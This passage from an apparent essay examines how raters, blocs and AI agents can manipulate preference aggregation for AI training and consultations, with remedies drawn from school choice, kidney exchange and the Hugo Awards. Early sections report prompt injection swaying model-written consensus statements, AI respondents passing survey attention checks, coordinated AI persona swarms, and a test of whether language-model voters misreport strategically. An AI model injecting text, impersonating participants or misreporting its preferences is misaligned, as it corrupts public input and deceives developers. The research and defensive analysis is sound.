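Consultations increasingly use language models to summarise what people write, which lets participants influence the result without winning votes. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) found that one participant's text could sway a model-written consensus statement, most easily when opinion was evenly divided, and that defences helped only partly. The Polis experiment avoided this problem because people moderated and merged the statements, and the ranking used votes.

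Participants can also have a language model write their answers. In a study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of people on a survey platform said they had used one to help with open-ended questions. Most were probably saving time, which is closer to carelessness than to strategic misreporting. But a developer that wants people's own reasons may end up with a chatbot whose answers partly reflect opinions that another chatbot supplied.

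Fully automated participants are a more serious threat. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported testing an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of attention checks. It kept to an assigned background and opinions throughout a survey, and cost about five cents per survey, compared with the $1.50 a person might earn. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have changed which candidate led in seven close national polls before the 2024 US election. Overturning a wider lead would take more responses, but in the earlier Polis example, ten votes in the right opinion group were enough to block a statement.

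*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that appear to agree independently. These personas could vary their wording and timing, which would defeat checks that look for identical behaviour. The paper doesn't report any consultation that has been captured this way.

AI agents may also vote, either on their own behalf or for people who have delegated the task to them. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models find misreports that would get them a better result. The test has 600 small elections under five voting rules, each with five voters and three to five options. Such a misreport exists in half of the elections. The model sees everyone else's ballot, and a program checks every ballot the model could have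 cast.

The paper gives scores only for simple comparison strategies, not for language models. In elections where a misreport could benefit the voter, an honest voter never finds one, random ballots succeed 22% of the time, and a perfect strategist always succeeds. Random ballots succeed most often under instant-runoff voting, at 30%, and least often under the Borda count, at 13%. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for those networks to manipulate and instant-runoff voting comparatively hard, so a rule's weakness to random ballots is a poor guide to how easily a system can learn to manipulate it.

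Each election in the test allows at most 120 different ballots. A current model that can write and run a short program could check them all, so ability is unlikely to be the main obstacle to misreporting when the model can see the other ballots. It is less clear whether a model would misreport without being told to, or how well it would do in a real consultation, where other people's votes are usually hidden.

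### Tay, 2016

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist and sexist messages, made more than 90,000 posts before the company took it offline. Some of those users had encouraged one another, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who exploited a weakness. Part of that weakness was that users could make Tay repeat whatever they typed.

Tay shows how quickly a group can learn to steer a system when anyone can join in and see the effect immediately. Members could try something, share what worked and try again within minutes. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations had no such feedback, because any change in a model came only after months of analysis and training. Tay's users also didn't have to outvote anyone, since a single message could produce an offensive reply.

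### The Hugo Awards, 2015

The Hugo Awards provide better evidence of how a bloc can exploit a counting rule. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the winners, and in 2015 anyone could become a voting member for $40. Each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. The rule worked well enough while members nominated independently, because their choices were scattered across thousands of eligible works.

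In 2015, two overlapping campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published lists of works for their supporters to nominate for the Hugo Awards. They objected to what they saw as a preference for literary or left-wing science fiction. Their supporters cast a minority of the 2,122 nominating ballots, but 51 of the Sad Puppies' 60 recommendations and 58 of the Rabid Puppies' 67 reached the final ballot. Some supporters may have sincerely admired everything on the lists, but those who nominated works they hadn't read in place of ones they liked better were misreporting strategically.

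Other members responded in the final vote, where they could rank "No Award" above the finalists. A record 5,950 people voted, and "No Award" won in five categories. This stopped the campaigns from winning those awards, but it also meant that no other work could win them.

They also changed how they counted nominations. Under the new rule, which took effect in 2017, each ballot is worth one point in a category, split equally among the works on it. The count repeatedly compares the two works with the fewest points and removes whichever appears on fewer ballots. Each ballot's point is then split equally among its remaining works.

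For example, suppose 100 bloc members all nominate the same five works. Another 450 people divide evenly among five popular works, 90 for each, and fill the rest of their ballots with obscure books that nobody else names. Under the old rule, the bloc's works win all five places by 100 nominations to 90. Under the new rule, the obscure books drop out first, which leaves each popular work with 90 points. The bloc's five works split its 100 points, so each has 20. Four of them drop out one after another, until the last has all 100 points. The number of finalists also rose to six, so the popular works get five places and the bloc gets one, which is close to its 18% share of the voters.

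The new rule isn't strategy-proof, because a member who fears that a favourite will drop out early can nominate it alone and give it a full point from the start. But the rule greatly reduces what a group gains when its members all nominate the same list, and nobody has to decide whether the group is sincere.

Consultations on AI values resemble the Hugo nominations when participants propose their own rules and few suggest the same ones. A simple count of the most popular suggestions would then favour any group that agreed on a list beforehand. Group-aware consensus makes it harder for such a group to force its list through, but it lets a small group block what most people want. AI consultations have also lacked a second vote like the one in which Hugo members rejected the slates. In OpenAI's study, for example, participants never saw the final proposals.

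A counting rule can't protect a vote from ballots cast in the names of people who don't exist. In 2024, the awards' administrators found that 377 of the 3,813 final ballots, almost 10%, were fraudulent. Most favoured one finalist, who would have won if the ballots had counted. The administrators threw them out and said they had no evidence that the finalist knew about the scheme. Some of the fake members had obviously invented names, a mistake that a more careful organiser could have avoided.

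### The FCC's 22 million comments, 2017

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Both sides benefited from fake comments. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. The campaign relied on marketing firms, most of which invented people's consent or reused personal details they had collected for other purposes. It spent $4.2 million on these comments and on letters to Congress, or a little under 50 cents each. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names.

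The totals were almost useless as a measure of public opinion. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, identified about 800,000 comments that appeared to be individually written and found that 99.7% of them opposed repeal. But people who write their own comments aren't a representative sample of Americans either.

The commission voted three to two for repeal in December 2017. The law didn't require it to follow the majority of comments, and it said it had considered the arguments in the comments instead of counting how many took each side. The fake comments therefore didn't decide the outcome as fake votes could. According to the attorney general's investigation, the broadband campaign wanted to make repeal look popular and so give the commission political cover.

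AI developers could be in a similar position. A company that can choose which suggestions to adopt can cite whichever apparent supporters agree with it, and a group that knows this has a reason to supply them. Such a campaign is much harder when the company recruits the participants than it was at the FCC, where anyone could submit comments under any name. But recruitment also limits how many people can take part, and OpenAI wants to include more people in future studies. If it relied on an open web form, a campaign could add participants for roughly the price of completing the form. In 2017, the broadband companies paid nearly 50 cents for each fake message, about ten times what Westwood's AI respondent cost per survey.

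## Which remedies from matching markets carry over to AI

School systems and hospitals have responded to gaming by changing their rules, their advice to participants and their control over who may report what. They had two advantages that AI developers usually lack: each participant got a separate place or organ, and the organiser knew who everyone was.

### Replacing the rule

Chen and Sönmez's school-choice experiment provides the clearest evidence for replacing a manipulable rule. Far more participants reported their preferences honestly under deferred acceptance than under the Boston mechanism. Sönmez adds that the experimenters deliberately did not tell participants that honesty was safe under deferred acceptance, so the rule produced this difference without advice.

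Small departures from a strategy-proof rule can restore the incentive to misreport. In 2003, New York City adopted a version of deferred acceptance to place nearly 100,000 students in more than 500 high school programmes, but it let each student rank only 12. A student whose 12 favourites are all very popular may do better to replace one with a safer programme.

A shared model has no separate places to assign, so deferred acceptance doesn't carry over. Developers can still use the narrower idea of limiting what a false report can achieve. They can take the median on a single scale, or count only which side each rater takes on each question, but both methods ignore how strongly people feel. Changing a rule can also be worthwhile even if the new rule isn't strategy-proof, as with the Hugo Awards' new nomination count.

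It also matters whether a rule looks safe from gaming to the people who use it. A Boston task force recommended top trading cycles, but officials chose deferred acceptance, partly because they feared that families would see trading priorities as something to game. For the same reason, a developer might prefer a majority vote on each question to the pessimistic median, since few raters could check for themselves how well the median resists gaming.

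### Explaining the rule

For years, most Seattle families didn't know that the district's school-assignment rule was strategy-proof. Sönmez reports that the district communicated its switch to deferred acceptance poorly, if at all. In a 2001 court deposition, the school board's president got part of the new rule wrong when trying to explain it. In 2007 Chris MacGregor, a parent and software engineer, got conflicting advice from school officials about how to rank schools. After three weeks of negotiation, the district let MacGregor read the source code, which confirmed that honest ranking was safe. Until then, families who asked a well-informed official had an advantage over those who were told not to "waste" their first choice.

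When honesty is everyone's best strategy, explaining the rule helps honest participants without helping a lone manipulator. The benefit may be small, since some Israeli psychology applicants submitted false lists despite being well advised. But explaining the rule takes little effort, and without an explanation people have to rely on rumour.

If the rule can be manipulated, the same openness shows people how to manipulate it. When a developer tells raters that it averages their scores, anyone who thinks an answer deserves a 3 can see that giving it a 0 would lower the average more. Telling raters only to be honest would be worse in one respect, because those who followed the advice would lose influence to those who realized they could gain by exaggerating. A developer should therefore check that honesty is in raters' interest before telling them so.

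Such advice also has to stay true over time. When Seattle proposed returning to the Boston mechanism, critics warned that many families would keep following advice that had been right under the old rule. AI developers change their training methods much more often than school districts change their assignment rules. A developer can easily keep a promise about a single consultation, such as "we will use the median of your scores", but not one about how a thumbs-down will affect future models.

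When a rule protects against manipulation by individuals but not by groups, even a good explanation of it can help raters manipulate it together. Raters who learn that a developer counts each question separately may realise that they can trade votes across questions. An organised group would probably work this out without the explanation.

### Keeping the rule secret

Families in Cambridge responded to a published rule, while the rule in Charlotte-Mecklenburg was unclear. This contrast is some field evidence for keeping the rule secret, but it is only suggestive because the two districts differed in other ways.

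Conitzer and colleagues caution that an organiser often can't guarantee that voters will stay ignorant of the rule. Seattle's rule stayed obscure until a parent read the code. An AI company's rule could leak through former employees or contractors. An organised group can also learn about the rule by experimenting, for example by giving false ratings on one topic and honest ratings on a similar one, then comparing how the next version of the model handles each.

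Boston's case for equal treatment is a stronger objection to secrecy. Keeping a manipulable rule secret makes treatment less equal, because it reserves the benefits of gaming for people with inside knowledge or the time to investigate. It also doesn't make everyone else honest, since raters who don't know how a chatbot learns will probably guess, as listeners in the music-player experiment seem to have done.

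Some secrets don't cause this harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under a random dictatorship, honesty remains a rater's best strategy even if the rater doesn't know how much weight each person has, provided the weights don't depend on what people report. A developer can also hide which questions are checks, or withhold the names of panel members until they have voted. The developer can change these secrets every round, which limits the damage from a leak.

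Keeping the counting method secret is probably most useful for feedback buttons, where it discourages casual attempts to manipulate the results and developers make few promises about how clicks count. In a public consultation, secrecy would defeat much of the purpose, since participants couldn't tell whether the developer had counted their votes fairly.

### Relying on large numbers

In a large enough group, one participant can do little to change the outcome. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) turns this into a standard for judging mechanisms. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if honesty is the best strategy for a participant who treats prices, or something that works like them, as fixed. In school choice, for example, the priority a student needs to get into each school works like a price. In a large but finite market, honesty need only be approximately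 best for a participant who does not know what the others will report and treats their reports as independent draws.

Deferred acceptance easily meets the standard, but the Boston mechanism does not. A family that ranks an oversubscribed school first can still lose its second choice, no matter how many families take part, and families in Boston gamed the mechanism even though the school system was large.

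Averaging ratings gives a single rater almost no reason to lie when there are many raters. Suppose 100,000 people score two answers from 0 to 10, and the developer trains the model to give the answer with the higher average. Of these people, 98,000 slightly prefer A, giving it an average of 6.05, compared with 6.00 for B. The other 2,000 think A deserves a 5 and B a 6, but could exaggerate by giving A a 0 and B a 10.

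| Who exaggerates | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.02900 | 6.00000 | A |
| One rater | 6.02895 | 6.00004 | A |
| All 2,000 | 5.92900 | 6.08000 | B |

One person's exaggeration narrows the gap by 0.00009 points. If that person doesn't know exactly how the others will vote, exaggerating could still change the result. The chance is roughly one in 5,000 if the difference between each person's scores for the two answers has a standard deviation of 4 points across individuals.

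The bloc of 2,000 succeeds because its members' reports are not independent. Just 498 people exaggerating in this way would be enough, while B would need 4,762 such supporters if they all scored honestly. Adding participants weakens the bloc only if the bloc doesn't grow at the same rate.

Having many participants also has a different effect when everyone shares the outcome. In a big school system, a family that lies can still end up at a worse school, so it has a reason to be honest. In a pool of 100,000 raters, a lie barely helps or harms the person who tells it. Raters therefore have little selfish reason either to lie or to be honest, and their honesty depends on conscience and habit.

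A large crowd may also provide few ratings on the topic that matters. If 100,000 users each rate 20 answers, spread evenly over 10,000 topics, each topic gets 200 ratings. A bloc of 2,000 users who all rate answers on the same topic can supply 40,000. The developer could prevent this by assigning topics at random, which would leave the bloc with about 4 of the 200 ratings on each. Random assignment is practical with hired raters, but chatbot users choose their own questions.

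### Choosing who takes part

Random selection limits a bloc's influence without anyone having to identify its members. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers borrow methods for choosing citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group deliberates on behalf of the public.

Suppose a developer fills 1,000 seats from a population of one million, of whom 10,000 (1%) belong to a bloc. The table shows how many seats the bloc can expect.

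| How the developer fills the seats | Bloc's seats |
|---|---|
| Random invitations, and everyone accepts | 10 |
| Random invitations, accepted by all bloc members and 10% of other people | 92 |
| Open enrolment, with a draw among applicants; half the bloc and 0.5% of other people apply | 503 |
| Open enrolment, first come, first served | Up to 1,000 |

If invitations are random and nobody refuses, the bloc will usually get between 4 and 16 seats. Refusals can undo much of this protection, because people with an agenda are more likely to accept. Screening can have a similar effect. If the developer admits only people who follow AI news, and this includes the whole bloc but only a quarter of everyone else, the bloc gets about 39 seats.

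Quotas for age, sex and region don't solve the problem, since a bloc may have members in every category. Conitzer and colleagues describe a more elaborate correction, in which a model learns how people with different characteristics rate answers and then predicts the ratings of a representative population. But if bloc members make up half the respondents in every category, they will still have half the influence on the corrected result. Asking applicants about their opinions would help the developer balance the panel, but bloc members could lie about those too.

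The more reliable remedy is to make ordinary people more likely to agree to take part, by paying them properly, contacting them repeatedly and keeping the task short. This takes money and staff. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) report in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that the main cost of large online consultations is usually the human work of recruiting and informing participants, interpreting the results and persuading decision-makers to use them, rather than the technology. As a result, many consultations remain one-off experiments.

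A small panel also makes each member worth bribing. Broadband companies spent $4.2 million on their net neutrality campaign, which would be enough to offer $42,000 to each of 100 panellists. Keeping panellists' names private until they have voted would help, because a briber has to find them first. Secret ballots would also help, because a briber couldn't check how a panellist voted.

Publishing anonymised votes could weaken that protection. If panellists can agree, disagree or pass on each statement, there are 59,049 possible voting patterns across ten statements, more than enough to tell 1,000 people apart. A buyer could assign each panellist a different pattern on ten unimportant statements and look for it in the published data. Publishing only totals would prevent this but make the count harder for outsiders to check. The published accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations contain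 no reports of attempted vote buying, so withholding individual votes would be a precaution.

Random selection excludes nearly everyone, including people who know something the panel doesn't. A developer could let anyone submit ideas and arguments, then have a randomly selected panel decide on them. Goldberg and colleagues describe a similar approach outside AI, where citizens' assemblies use platforms like Polis to collect views from the wider public. A bloc can still flood the first stage with suggestions, but their number doesn't decide the outcome.

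### Identity checks and limits per person

Random selection and limits on voting both depend on knowing that each participant is a different person. Conitzer and colleagues observe that voting under several names is a serious concern online but irrelevant when a university department votes by raising hands. Schools and hospitals are more like the department because they know who their pupils and patients are.

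Identity checks would have stopped many of the fake ballots in the 2024 Hugo Awards, but not the slates of 2015, which real members nominated. Per-person limits have the same weakness, since they can stop a bloc from casting more than its share of the votes but can't reduce that share.

These checks may also discourage honest participants. Goldberg and colleagues treat proof of humanity, meaning ways to show that an online participant is a person, as a balance between authenticity, privacy and free speech. They warn that surveillance leads people to censor themselves and that poor and rural communities have less access to digital technology. Someone who has to show a passport before rating answers about abortion or their own government may give a safe answer instead of a true one, in which case the check itself would cause misreporting. The developer could reduce this risk by having a separate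 organisation verify people and give each one a single-use anonymous code.

### Discounting copied answers

Participants can also influence a result by adding options. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split evenly between them, letting the Indian restaurant win with 48%.

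In RLHF, near-copies of an answer can change the result by making some comparisons count more than once. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A's percentages add up to 120 and B's to 115 (40 against A and 75 against C), so a reward model trained equally on all three comparisons scores A higher. If someone adds a near-copy of C, A's total rises to 180 and B's to 190, so the model scores B higher even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

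In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method is vulnerable to near-copies. Their proposed fix represents answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together, and weights each answer by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. A near-copy therefore takes most of its weight from the original. In one of their examples, an answer has a weight of 0.375 on its own, and a combined weight of 0.42 with a similar answer that is added later. In the example with A, B and C, if C and its copy together kept C's original weight, A would stay ahead.

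Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played raters with different interests in food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the scores under the weighted method. The researchers say this single example doesn't show how often copies cause trouble in practice. Their proof also assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, but in real training an answer may appear only once.

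The method is most relevant where participants can add options, as in a consultation that invites proposals. In Anthropic's consultation, moderators removed duplicates by hand. Hired raters usually compare answers that a model has written, so they have little chance to add copies. Automatic weighting also depends on a good measure of similarity. Software may rate two rules as similar when they differ only by the word "not", even though people feel very differently about them.

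Clone-robust weighting gives less weight to duplicated answers, but it doesn't give less weight to coordinated raters. If 2,000 people misreport the same preference between two distinct answers, all 2,000 choices still count. Giving less weight to people who vote alike would also reduce the influence of honest people who agree.

### Auditing reports after the fact

The audits of Boston's school rankings and of the 2024 Hugo ballots worked because the auditors knew roughly what honest reports should look like. AI developers rarely know this when they ask people for their opinions.

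Even a fairly accurate test can do harm when most people are honest. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 raters belong to a bloc, and a test flags 90% of them and 5% of the honest raters. It would flag 1,800 bloc members and 4,900 honest raters, so 73% of the people flagged would be honest. Conitzer and colleagues raise a related worry that someone could get rid of inconvenient feedback by correcting people's answers for psychological biases.

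When a voting pattern looks suspicious, asking again is better than deleting votes. If 60% of users who click on answers about a topic want a more permissive model, the developer can put the same question to 1,000 randomly chosen people, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If only 45% of the sample agrees, the clicks are a poor guide to general opinion, and the developer can act on the difference without accusing anyone of lying. A campaign may have produced the clicks, or users of that topic may simply have unusual views.

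Developers can also audit the rule before using it, by having software search for the most profitable lie under many combinations of preferences. If the search finds a profitable lie, the rule is manipulable. But An and Du warn that these searches can underestimate the gain from lying, so a mechanism that looks safe during training may fail against a stronger attack.

### Crediting groups that disclose everything

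Hospitals had good reason to withhold easy-to-match kidney pairs until platforms offered credit for registering them. Liver exchange sometimes gives pairs who could manage alone a reason to join without any credit, because it can lower the donor's risk. About four or five living donors in 1,000 die after giving the larger right lobe of the liver, compared with one in 1,000 after giving the left. A donor whose own patient needs the right lobe may be able to give the left to a smaller patient elsewhere, while that patient's donor provides a suitable lobe in return. Sönmez, who helped design a liver exchange programme in Malatya, Turkey, thinks its results since August 2023 are mainly due to its policy of encouraging pairs who could manage alone to join.

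For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a benefit that a group gets only by being open. A nurses' association could disclose its members, its funding and any instructions it had given members about rating answers. In return, the developer would promise to investigate the association's complaints and publish a response. Nurses who had found a real error about a drug would gain more from this than from rating answers anonymously, while a group with a false complaint would gain little.

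The incentive is weaker when the dispute is about values, because the developer has no facts to check and can offer only a hearing. Extra votes would be a bad reward, since groups would exaggerate their membership or split up to collect more. A formal hearing would also give organised people a way to be heard that others lack. Some groups would still prefer to campaign in secret, and the developer would have to rely on the same imperfect audits to catch them.

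### Matching remedies to the four channels

In the table, "tested" means someone has tried the remedy in that channel, with real people or with simulated attacks on real votes. "Proved" means the support is mainly mathematical and depends on its assumptions. "Conjecture" means the case rests on reasoning or evidence from other settings.

| Remedy | Hired raters | Chatbot users' clicks | Ranking sites | Public consultations |
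|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the rule | Proved, if each question counts separately | Conjecture | Conjecture | Proved for one scale or two options |
| Explain the rule | Conjecture | Conjecture | Conjecture; may instruct blocs | Conjecture |
| Keep the rule secret | Conjecture | Conjecture | Conjecture | Conjecture; undermines trust in the count |
| Rely on large numbers | Proved against individuals only | Proved against individuals, on topics many people rate | Tested; near-ties remain easy to move | Proved against individuals only |
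| Select at random | Proved for assigning questions | Conjecture | Tested; random pairings slow an attack | Proved for choosing people, if few refuse |
| Check identity and limit votes | Conjecture | Conjecture | Tested in part; automated votes have passed bot checks | Conjecture |
| Discount copied answers | Proved; one test with simulated raters | Conjecture | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Audit reports afterwards | Conjecture on questions of value | Conjecture | Tested; catches crude attacks better than adaptive ones | Conjecture |
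| Credit full disclosure | Conjecture | Conjecture | Conjecture | Conjecture |
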